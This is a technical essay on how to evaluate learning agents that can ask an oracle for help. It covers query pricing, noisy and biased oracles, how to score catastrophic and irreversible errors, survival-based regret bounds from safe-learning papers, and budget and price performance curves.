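*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where even a perfectly reliable answer leaves out information the agent needs. A program recommends conferences to a student and asks professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers,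 for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the professors would give the same answers, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better.

A professor who never makes mistakes will prefer application papers to benchmark papers whether an application paper is worth 8 or 6, so the program can't tell which conference to recommend. A less reliable professor makes more mistakes when the values are close, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. With β = 0.5 in the formula above, the professor prefers the application paper 82% of the time if it is worth 8 and 62% of the time if it is worth 6. Too much noise hides the difference again. The noisy professor in Freedman and colleagues' experiment has β = 0.01, which gives 50.7% and 50.2%, and a program would need tens of thousands of answers to tell those apart.

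### Learning from the oracle and letting it act

A query can raise return in two ways. Its information value is the extra return the agent earns later because of what it learned. Its substitution value is the extra return from having the oracle make the current decision. A label that arrives after the action has only information value, while a deferral has substitution value even if the agent learns nothing from watching the oracle.

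An agent that defers is hard to compare with one that buys labels. In an invented example, the deferring agent hands over one task in ten, gains 0.5 points each time and never improves. The other agent asks for a label after each of its first 100 tasks, then earns 0.06 points more on every later task. Each query deducts 0.3 points.

| Tasks in the run | Deferring agent: queries | Gain after fees | Label-buying agent: queries | Gain after fees |
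|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 100 | −24 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 564 |

At 1,000 tasks the two agents have made the same number of queries and have nearly the same score. If the oracle were removed, the label-buying agent would keep its 0.06 points per task, while the deferring agent would lose its whole gain.

Reporting deferrals and labels separately lets a reader see how much of the work the oracle did and recalculate the score with other prices. It doesn't show what each agent has learned, so the evaluator can also run each one again at the end with the oracle switched off.

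### Four rules for pricing and choosing queries

The simplest rule is to charge the same price for every query. This works when an agent can make only one kind of query, but otherwise it encourages the agent to ask for the largest answer available, because a five-minute demonstration costs the same as a four-second comparison.

Charging for the oracle's time removes that incentive, and multiplying by a wage accounts for specialists who cost more per minute. But time doesn't capture how tiring the questions are. An agent that always asks about whatever it is least sure of may ask hard questions that jump from one subject to another. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites this problem, which Racca and colleagues raised earlier, as a reason not to judge agents only by how few answers they need.

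A third rule ranks queries by expected information gain per unit of cost. The agent calculates how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward, averages over the answers it expects, and divides by the cost of the query. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) extended information gain to several kinds of query, so that an agent can compare a demonstration with a correction or a preference on one scale. It also lets the designer set the cost of each kind.

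The order of queries can affect how much the agent learns. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that collecting demonstrations before choosing preference questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The agent can use the demonstrations to pick better questions. It learns less from each new question over time, and the version of this method in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) stops when another question is no longer worthwhile.

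The fourth rule ranks queries by expected gain in return, including substitution value, per unit of cost. Using the table of minutes and bits, suppose that deferring one risky decision would add 6 points of return and a demonstration would add 15 over the rest of the run. The deferral gains 12 points per dollar and the demonstration 6, even though the demonstration can carry ten times as many bits per dollar. This rule matches what the evaluator cares about, but the agent has to predict how each answer would change its later actions. If it considers only the next query, it can stop too early, as the greedy rule did in the bandit example.

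An evaluator can set the fee using equal pricing or time-based pricing. The other two rules are for the agent to decide how to spend its money, and the evaluator shouldn't use them to set the fee. Charging by the bit would penalise an agent for choosing informative questions, and charging by the gain in return would cancel the benefit of asking useful ones.

### A robot that can ask, learn or hand over the task

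Vats and colleagues tested several of these choices together. Their robot moves objects to the places a user prefers. It can request a demonstration of how to handle an object, ask where the user wants it, or hand it over to the user. A preference request costs 20, a hand-over costs 80, and each object the robot moves itself costs 10. A demonstration costs 50, 100 or 200, to represent teachers who find teaching easy or hard. Dropping an object or putting it in the wrong place costs 100.

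The right choice depends on how often an object will appear. If a demonstration costs 100, learning to move an object that appears n times costs 100 + 20 + 10n, while handing it over each time costs 80n. Learning is therefore cheaper if the object appears at least twice. If a demonstration costs 200, learning is cheaper only if the object appears at least four times.

Their planner, COIL, makes this calculation for all upcoming tasks together. It asks for a preference only if the fee plus the expected cost of the plan after the answer does not exceed the cost of the current plan. The table compares COIL with a robot that chooses queries by information gain. The results are averages over 30 simulated sequences of 15 objects.

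| Price of a demonstration | Robot | Demonstrations | Hand-overs | Preference requests | Total cost |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | COIL | 4.43 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 631 |
| 50 | Information gain | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 | 631 |
| 100 | COIL | 4.13 | 2.77 | 4.13 | 840 |
| 100 | Information gain | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 | 974 |
| 200 | COIL | 0.37 | 13.2 | 0.53 | 1,158 |
| 200 | Information gain | 4.17 | 2.7 | 6.87 | 1,310 |

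At the lowest price, the two robots behave differently but have exactly the same total cost. For an object that appears only once, the robot can pay 50 for a demonstration, 20 for a preference and 10 to move it. That adds up to 80, the same as it would pay to hand the object to the user. The total cost therefore doesn't show that one robot hands 2.43 objects to the user and the other hands over none.

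Vats and colleagues report each kind of query separately, so a reader can recalculate the totals with different prices. If a hand-over costs 50 instead of 80, COIL's total for the same behaviour is about 558, while the information-gain robot's is still 631. If a hand-over costs 110, COIL's total rises to about 704 and the information-gain robot has the lower total.

A robot that handed over all 15 objects would cost 1,200 points, whatever the price of a demonstration. When a demonstration costs 200 points, COIL saves only 42 points compared with that robot, and the information-gain robot does worse than if it had learned nothing.

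In one simulation, a robot arm had to pack 30 objects, including mugs too wide for its gripper, which nobody could teach it to lift. When demonstrations cost 200 points, the information-gain robot handed over all 30 objects but still asked an average of 6.4 questions about where the user wanted them. The waste came from these questions, which cost 128 points and reduced the robot's uncertainty without changing what it did.

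These comparisons favour COIL in some respects, because it knows the full list of upcoming tasks in advance and Vats and colleagues designed the information-gain robot themselves. On a real conveyor belt, where each hand-over cost 50, COIL's cost averaged 870 over four runs of 20 objects. A rival planner that asked for preferences whenever it was unsure averaged 1,075, more than the 1,000 for handing over all 20 objects. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn how to lift a white mug, and COIL's cost rose to 1,280.

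### The hidden price of a turn

Freedman and colleagues set prices for queries in a simulated vaccine trial. The agent gives each patient one of two vaccines or no vaccine, and can use three kinds of test to learn which symptoms indicate COVID-19. A symptom survey costs $1.20, which is ten minutes' pay at the US federal minimum wage. An antigen test costs $42, and a more accurate RT-PCR test costs $62. Freedman and colleagues say they scaled these prices by 0.05, but the fees they list, 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, are the dollar prices times 0.005.

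At each step the agent can either treat a patient or run a test, so every test also uses up a turn, which is a larger loss than the fee. The better vaccine is worth 7.5 points per patient, the other 5.75 and no vaccine 5, so a random choice is worth 6.08 on average. Including the fee, an agent that would otherwise have chosen at random gives up about 6.09 points for a survey and about 6.39 for an RT-PCR test. The dollar price of the RT-PCR test is about 50 times as high, but the total loss is only 5% higher. The experiment is therefore more informative about when to test than about which test is worth its price.

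An agent that chose treatments at random and never tested earned slightly more than Freedman and colleagues' agent, but it never found out which vaccine was best. A vaccine trial is mainly meant to find that out, and most of the value of knowing comes after the trial ends. If the score covers only the trial, it will understate the value of the tests, so the evaluator should either add a reward for identifying the best vaccine or report separately whether the agent identified it.

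### When the oracle is wrong

Comparing prices per answer requires knowing how accurate the answers are. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time provides at most 0.03 bits per answer, while a specialist who is right 95% of the time provides up to 0.71 bits, about 25 times as much. The specialist could charge 15 times as much per answer and still be cheaper per bit. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies how an agent can choose among teachers when it knows their error rates in advance.

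This comparison assumes that errors are independent, so that the agent can average them out. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse what happens when they aren't. Their agent receives one comparison from each of M sources in each of K episodes. For each source, they add up how far its probability of preferring one trajectory differs from an ideal oracle's, and assume that the total is at most ω. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret grows as

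√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, this gives 150 for one source, 100 for four and 60 for a hundred. A hundred sources supply a million labels, and even a million more could not bring the figure below 50. A total bias of 50 over 10,000 episodes averages half a percentage point per episode. Shi and colleagues also show that an agent that pools the answers as if they were unbiased can do far worse, with regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. These figures exclude any fee for the labels.

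Bias can also affect only a few situations. In a working paper, Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds that differ only in a share α of situations. There, the oracle's answers lean slightly towards one action in one world and towards the other action in the other world, with a probability of 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Answers about all other situations don't help the agent tell the worlds apart. If choosing the wrong policy costs γ, then after asking about n situations as they arise, the agent's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

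(γ/4) × exp(−8nαε²), approximately, when ε is small

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, 1,000 queries lower this minimum by only 18%. If the agent can recognise the difficult situations, about 460 queries reduce its expected loss to a tenth of γ, but it has to wait for some 46,000 situations to come up before it can make them all. At c = 0.3, querying only the difficult situations costs about 138 points, while querying every situation costs about 13,800.

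This calculation assumes that the oracle's answers differ between the two worlds. If a reviewer favours the same action whichever one is better, the answers are the same in both worlds and no number of queries will reveal the mistake.

Even correct answers can mislead an agent that can't see what the oracle sees. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car whose simulator had no ambulances, so the car can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without. Suppose an ambulance is present in 2% of these cases. Even if the oracle judges every case correctly, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 answers will all be "acceptable". Many "acceptable" answers therefore don't show that the car is safe, although one "unacceptable" answer is enough to show that it has a blind spot.

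### Choosing among several experts

When experts differ in both accuracy and price, an agent can compare them by adding the expected cost of each expert's errors to its fee. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows the cost of an expert to be a weight times its error plus a fixed fee. Suppose an error costs 1 point. An expert that is wrong 10% of the time and charges 0.02 has an expected cost of 0.12, which is less than the 0.14 for an expert that is wrong 4% of the time and charges 0.10. On harder cases, where the cheaper expert is wrong 20% of the time, its expected cost rises to 0.22, so the agent should pay the higher fee if the other expert's accuracy doesn't change.

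The agent first has to learn which expert is good at what, and that also costs money. Standard training methods ask every expert about every training example. DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm picks one expert at random for each example, and is more likely to pay for its answer when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to answers it had a low chance of buying, so that buying selectively doesn't bias the estimates.

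The algorithm reportedly matches the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and saves more when there are more experts. Part of this saving is built into the design, because an algorithm that asks at most one expert per example can't use more than a third of the standard method's queries with three experts, or more than a tenth with ten. A fairer test of how well it chooses would compare it with an agent that asks one random expert about every example.

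## Counting catastrophic and irreversible errors

In the last example, an expert's error lost the agent 1 point, which it could earn back on later tasks. Most regret guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every mistake this way. Catastrophes violate this assumption, so the evaluator has to decide how to count them, and then how to measure them when they may not happen even once in a thousand tasks.

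### The two-door trap

Suppose an agent must go through one of two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives 1 point per step and the other to a room that gives nothing, and neither room has an exit. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is (1 − p) × T when the left door is the good one and p × T when it is the bad one. At least one of these is T/2 or more. Over 10,000 steps, every agent has an expected loss of at least 5,000 points in one of the two cases. A longer run doesn't help, because the agent can learn which door was good only by going through one.

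*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments like this to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps are possible. Published bounds avoid this problem by ruling out traps, returning the agent to the start after each episode, or comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. With that last comparison, an agent behind the wrong door has no further regret, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across.

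Bandits have no states in which an agent can get stuck, but their regret bounds assume a limit on the loss from a single bad choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) drops that assumption. In each round, the agent can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or commit and receive a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The loss can grow with the distance between the current situation and familiar ones. If that distance has an infinite average, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Ordinary bandit algorithms run a similar risk because they start by trying every arm.

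An evaluator who restarts the agent after every crash treats crashes as recoverable. The agent then loses only the rest of that episode, even if the crash would have destroyed the real machine.

### Four ways to score a catastrophe

The net score uses a finite penalty, L. With c = 0.3 and L = 50, a query with no other benefit is worth making if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.3/50, or 0.6 percentage points. A finite penalty suits damage that has a price, such as the cost of replacing a robot arm. It works badly when the loss is unbounded, or when people can't agree on L, because the choice of L can change which agent ranks first. Any finite L also lets an agent make up for a catastrophe by earning enough extra return, here 50 points.

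If a catastrophe ends the run, the evaluator could drop L and use the lost return as the penalty. However, that penalty shrinks as the run goes on. A catastrophe on task 10 of 1,000 forfeits the return from 990 tasks, while one on the last task forfeits almost nothing, so an agent near the end of its run has little reason to be careful.

Another option is to cap the probability of a catastrophe and rank the agents that stay under the cap by return minus fees. This suits an operator with a fixed safety requirement. A cap of 5% over 1,000 tasks allows a risk of about 1 in 19,500 per task. Of the five invented agents, only Always-ask meets this limit. Agents gain nothing by staying well below the cap, so the score rewards them for taking any risk that raises their return until they reach it. The cap also passes an agent at 4.9% and fails one at 5.1%, a difference that only an enormous test could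 detect.

Researchers often model safety limits as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost within limits. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that are guaranteed to respect limits they don't know at the start. Both need to begin with a policy that is safe by some margin, to be reset periodically, and to observe the safety costs. When a single error can be irreversible, an agent may have none of these.

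A lexicographic rule compares catastrophes first and uses return only to break ties, so no amount of return can make up for a catastrophe. If the evaluator knows the exact probabilities, ties are rare and return hardly ever matters. An agent that refuses every task at no risk beats one that completes every task with a one-in-a-billion risk. If the evaluator has only observed counts, many comparisons depend on luck. Ask-200's catastrophe rate is twice Ask-300's, but when each does one run of 1,000 tasks, Ask-200 has fewer catastrophes about 18% of the time and the two tie about 35% of the time. Treating all rates below some threshold as equal would make return matter again, but that turns the rule into a cap on the catastrophe rate.

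The last option is to score the agent by its survival probability, the chance that the whole run contains no catastrophe:

Survival probability = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

μ_t is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on step t, given that none has happened before. Because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, the product is correct even when the risks on different steps are related. The table uses the simpler assumption that every task carries the same independent risk. For Never-ask, that gives 0.996 to the power of 1,000, or about 2%.

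| Agent | Expected catastrophes | Risk per task | Survival over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never-ask | 4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Ask-100 | 2 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Ask-200 | 1 | 0.1% | 37% |
| Ask-300 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 61% |
| Always-ask | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A finite penalty and a survival score can rank the same improvements differently. With L = 50, going from 4 expected catastrophes to 2 is worth 100 points, and going from 0.5 to 0 is worth 25. In survival probability, the first change adds 12 percentage points and the second adds 39. Survival is the better measure when a single catastrophe would end the project, and the penalty is better when each catastrophe does separate damage.

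Survival probability also depends on whether catastrophes occur independently. Suppose an agent has a fault that causes 40 catastrophes in one run out of ten and none in the others. It averages 4 per run, like Never-ask, so its penalty is the same, but its survival probability is 90%.

Survival probability ignores return, so an agent that refuses every task scores 100% if refusing is safe. It also ignores every catastrophe after the first. Over long runs, it approaches zero for any agent with a constant risk per task. Over 10,000 tasks, Ask-300 survives 0.7% of the time and Ask-200 about 0.005%, and both would look like zero on a chart. Taking logarithms fixes this, because the negative logarithm of survival probability is roughly the expected number of catastrophes when each task's risk is small.

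### Survival as a learning objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell base a theory of querying on this product. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or queries an oracle, which they call a mentor. After a query, the mentor acts in the agent's place and the agent sees the action, so each query also provides a demonstration. The payoff for a step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that step. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

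Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. Ordinary learning theory requires only that average regret per step approach zero. A total regret of √T over T steps meets that standard. When T is 10,000, the total is 100, or 1% per step. If that 1% were a risk of catastrophe, the agent could expect 100 catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also require the query rate to approach zero.

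The agent needs to know which inputs it can handle alone. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer what it learns between similar inputs, which they call local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's action from an earlier input, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most a constant λ times the distance between the two inputs. Without such an assumption, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even in settings where ordinary learning succeeds.

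### Why a shrinking query rate can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any algorithm whose query rate approaches zero has regret approaching 1 on some tasks. The agent is nearly certain not to survive these tasks, although the mentor is certain to. This holds even if the agent knows λ and every input in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to guess in every section it hasn't queried.

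The number of sections has to be larger than the number the agent can query but smaller than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that, when λ = 1, an agent that was wrong on every step would still survive about 61% of the time. Plaut and colleagues choose roughly the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of steps.

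For a million steps and 1,000 queries, that makes about 31,600 sections. The agent knows the safe action in at most 1,000 of them. In the rest, it guesses wrong about half the time, making about 484,000 mistakes. With λ = 1, each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, and about 1 in 126,000 on average. These risks are too small to alarm an evaluator inspecting any single step, but together they reduce the agent's probability of survival to about 2%.

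This is a worst case because the mentor's correct action switches thousands of times with no pattern for the agent to learn. Most real tasks are probably more regular.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows and can learn. VC dimension is one measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class's policies can assign actions in every possible combination. Policies that act when a reading exceeds some cut-off and otherwise hold back have a VC dimension of 1. For any single reading, the class includes a policy that acts and one that holds back, but no policy in it acts on the lower of two readings and holds back on the higher.

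A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are spread out, meaning that no small region is much more likely than it would be under a fixed baseline distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner. The cut-off policies on a continuous scale don't meet this condition because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

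The algorithm combines two kinds of query. It queries the mentor on a small, random share of steps and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. On other steps, it picks a policy according to these weights and checks the action that policy proposes. If the current input is too far from every stored input on which the mentor took that action, it queries the mentor. This limits the risk from each mistake.

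The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest possible risk per mistake. For inputs described by one number, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes in T steps, each with a risk of at most T^(−2/3). In a run of a million steps, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total added risk of about 1%. The agent makes about T^(5/6) queries, which is 100,000 in this run, or 10% of steps. In a run of a billion steps, the added risk falls to 0.1% and the query rate falls to about 3%.

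Adding up the risks this way is valid because the difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their factors, as long as the mentor's factor is at least as large as the agent's on every step. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum itself, so the result covers total damage as well as the chance of any catastrophe.

### Adding reward when errors are irreversible

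An agent that only avoids catastrophes may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the theory to Markov decision processes in which the agent also earns reward, some moves are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Its regret measure compares the agent's rewards in the states it reaches with the mentor's rewards in the states the mentor would have reached from the same start. If the agent takes the bad door and the mentor would have taken the good one, regret includes the reward lost at every remaining step.

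The algorithm builds on a learner that makes few mistakes when it sees the mentor's action on every step. Letting the learner see that action only on a random share of steps increases the number of mistakes in proportion. The algorithm also queries the mentor in unfamiliar states, which limits the risk from each mistake. An algorithm with this guarantee provably also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change.

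As a rough example, suppose the agent runs for a million steps, one number describes each state, the original learner makes one mistake, λ is 1, and constants and logarithms don't matter. The agent asks at random about 31,600 times, which raises the expected number of mistakes to about 32. It also asks whenever the distance to a familiar state exceeds 0.001, which adds about 1,000 queries and limits the risk of each mistake to 0.001, for a total of about 0.03. At any step, the agent's chance of being in a good state is then at most about 0.03 below the mentor's. If each step is worth up to 1 point, the agent scores at most about 31,600 points less than the mentor, or 3% of the maximum.

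The last stage works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them and its guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs at once. The proof can therefore use payoffs that describe the chance of moving to a good state. In one particular environment, an agent can avoid catastrophe without earning a high return, for example by doing nothing.

Both regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)), where D is the number of quantities that describe a state. This guarantee is weak for complicated tasks. Ignoring constants, the query rate falls to 10% after 10,000 steps when D = 1, but only after 10²² steps when D = 10. The agent must also measure similarity between states perfectly. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would mislead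 the agent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

They treat regret and queries as separate objectives and say it is unclear how to choose a weight to combine them. An evaluator who sets a query price c has to choose that weight anyway.

### Learning from what an advisor is willing to do

Kosoy's earlier result needs fewer queries but assumes a simpler world, with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment. The agent discounts future rewards, so it effectively plans over a horizon of H steps, and it can delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. Even an advisor that acts at random would qualify if every action is safe.

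The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe under all of them, because the advisor never enters traps. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates and watches what the advisor does.

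Each delegation is informative because the plausible hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, or ln N units of uncertainty, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold η. Kosoy proves that each delegation removes uncertainty of order ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε). Dropping hypotheses lets the agent act without certainty, but there is a small chance, at most about ηN, that it drops the true one, which could lead it into a trap.

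With the best choice of threshold, regret grows with the horizon H as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, those terms are 1,000 and 10. But the factors multiplying them are large and grow with the number of hypotheses N as N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound doesn't improve on the worst possible score until the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps.

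Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the environment, so an agent that always delegates to a mediocre advisor can have high regret. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that always asks has no regret, and only the separate query count shows that it has learned nothing.

### Safe compared with whom

These results guarantee safety only relative to the mentor. An agent with a regret of 0.02 survives a run 88% of the time if its mentor survives 90% of the time. But if the mentor survives only 2% of the time, an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has the same regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

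A mentor who seems reliable on single tasks may be too unreliable for a long run. With one catastrophic error per 10,000 tasks, an oracle has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 tasks and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000. At that error rate, Always-ask's survival over 1,000 tasks in the running example would fall from 100% to 90%. An evaluator who reports regret against a mentor should also report the mentor's survival probability.

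Liaw and Plaut study agents with no mentor, since supplying a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. Their agent commits only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones, and otherwise abstains. Its average regret approaches zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but not if every input is very unfamiliar. In that case, as in the two-door example, the agent can't safely find out whether committing would gain 1 point each time or lose more than the whole run could gain, though here it can abstain.

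### How many clean tasks show that an agent is safe

The theory uses probabilities of catastrophe, but a test usually gives only a count, which is often zero for a careful agent. If the true rate is r per task and tasks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n tasks is about e^(−rn), which equals 5% when rn is about 3. After n tasks without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

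An evaluator needs about 6,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 0.5 per 1,000. A single clean run of 1,000 tasks shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per 1,000, and Ask-100, with a rate of 2 per 1,000, would have such a run 14% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent survives 1,000 tasks at least 95% of the time, the evaluator needs about 58,000 clean tasks.

Good agents can also fail the test. Ask-300, whose true rate is exactly 0.5 per 1,000, would get through 6,000 tasks without a catastrophe only 5% of the time. An agent needs a rate of about 1 in 57,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. If the evaluator allows one catastrophe, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the test needs about 9,500 tasks. For 99% confidence with no catastrophes, the bound is 4.6/n and the test needs about 9,200 tasks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends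 choosing the confidence level to suit the study instead of always using 95%.

Medical researchers have long used this bound for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports none to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long. Thoroughness matters for agents too. If the evaluator notices only half of all catastrophes, the bound doubles to 6/n and the test needs 12,000 clean tasks.

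The bound also applies to subgroups, but it is much weaker there. If 2% of driving situations involve an ambulance, as in the earlier example of blind spots, a test of 6,000 situations includes about 120 with ambulances, so a clean result shows only that the catastrophe rate around ambulances is probably below 2.5%. If all the risk lies in those situations, 120 clean tests with ambulances are as informative as 6,000 ordinary ones. But the evaluator has to know where the risk lies, and tests chosen this way will miss any danger that nobody thought of.

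It is better to report the upper bound on an agent's error rate alongside the error count and the number of tasks, and to leave it out of the score, because the bound is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make a rare effect look more common than it is. Similarly, if two agents make no catastrophic or irreversible errors, one over 1,000 tasks and the other over 6,000, their upper bounds are 3 and 0.5 per 1,000. Including these bounds in the net score with L = 50 would deduct 150 points from the first agent and 25 from the second, only because the first was tested on fewer tasks.

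### Severity grades and near misses

Because catastrophes are rare, evaluators may want to grade all errors by severity, which gives a test more events to count. But combining the grades into one score requires more weights like L. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a catastrophe as 50, an agent with 60 minor errors looks worse than one whose only error was a catastrophe. Reporting a separate count for each grade avoids the weights, but someone still has to grade every error, and graders may disagree.

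Another way is to count near misses. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but didn't. It also describes Heinrich's old ratio of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, but cautions that this ratio, often called a law, was only an estimate. If the ratio held for Ask-300, its 0.5 catastrophes per 1,000 tasks would come with 150 near misses, enough to measure in a single run.

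The ratio of near misses to catastrophes need not be the same for every agent. Suppose one agent has 150 near misses per 1,000 tasks and one catastrophe for every 300 near misses, while another has 30 near misses per 1,000 tasks and one catastrophe for every 30. Judged by near misses, the second agent appears five times as safe, but it causes twice as many catastrophes. Near misses are more useful for comparing versions of the same agent, though a change in training could still alter the ratio.

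If an agent is about to make a fatal error but asks the oracle first, and the oracle stops it, the evaluator could count the event as a near miss or as a well-chosen query. Penalising these events would discourage the agent from asking when it most needs to, but leaving them out would hide how much its safety depends on the oracle. The evaluator can record what the agent would have done without an answer, and report these averted errors separately from dangerous actions the agent took without asking but that happened to do no harm.

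## Performance curves by query budget and by query price

An evaluator often doesn't know what a query will cost the people who use the agent. A hospital and a games studio, for example, may value an hour of an expert's time very differently. The evaluator can therefore measure the agent at many query budgets or prices and plot the results.

The budget curve, G(B), is the return an agent earns when it may make at most B queries. The price curve, V(c), is the best net score available at price c to someone who can choose the number of queries:

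V(c) = maximum over B of [G(B) − c × B]

To draw a budget curve, the evaluator should run the agent afresh at each budget and tell it the limit. Cutting off a run partway gives a different result. If Always-ask, from the running example, loses access to the oracle after its first 100 tasks and then behaves like Never-ask, it earns 100 points on those tasks and 0.9 on each of the other 900, or 910 in total. Ask-100 makes the same number of queries but earns 950 because it chooses which tasks to ask about. An agent that asked about 100 tasks at random would also average 910. Random asking therefore gives a useful baseline, a straight line from 900 points with no queries to 1,000 points with 1,000 queries. An agent chooses its questions well only to the extent that its budget curve lies above this line.

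### From one curve to the other

Suppose the five invented agents are five settings of one agent and L is 0, so only return and queries count. At c = 0.2, Never-ask nets 900, Ask-100 nets 930, Ask-200 nets 915, Ask-300 nets 910 and Always-ask nets 800. V(0.2) is the highest of these, 930. Repeating this calculation at every price gives the whole curve.

| Query price c | Best setting | V(c) |
|---|---|---:|
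| 0 to 0.043 | Always-ask | 1,000 − 1,000c |
| 0.043 to 0.1 | Ask-300 | 970 − 300c |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Ask-100 | 950 − 100c |
| Above 0.5 | Never-ask | 900 |

Each boundary is the extra return divided by the extra queries. Going from 300 queries to 1,000 adds 30 points for 700 queries, so it is worthwhile only below a price of about 0.043 points per query. Ask-200 is not the best choice at any price, because going from 100 queries to 200 adds 5 points, while the next 100 add 15. At a price of 0.08, someone who considered only the next 100 queries would stop at 100 and net 942, although 300 queries would net 946.

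The price curve V(c) is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Each setting makes a fixed number of queries, B, so its net score is a straight line that falls by B points for every point added to the price. V(c) is the highest of these lines at each price, and the maximum of several straight lines is always convex. The slope of V at any price is minus the number of queries the best setting makes there. At c = 0.2 the best setting makes 100 queries, so raising the price by 0.01 lowers V by 1 point. At a boundary, two settings tie for best, and the slope jumps because they make different numbers of queries.

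The calculation also works in reverse, with one loss of detail. V(c) is at least G(B) − cB at every price, so G(B) can't be more than V(c) + cB, and the tightest of these limits is

G(B) ≤ minimum over c of [V(c) + c × B]

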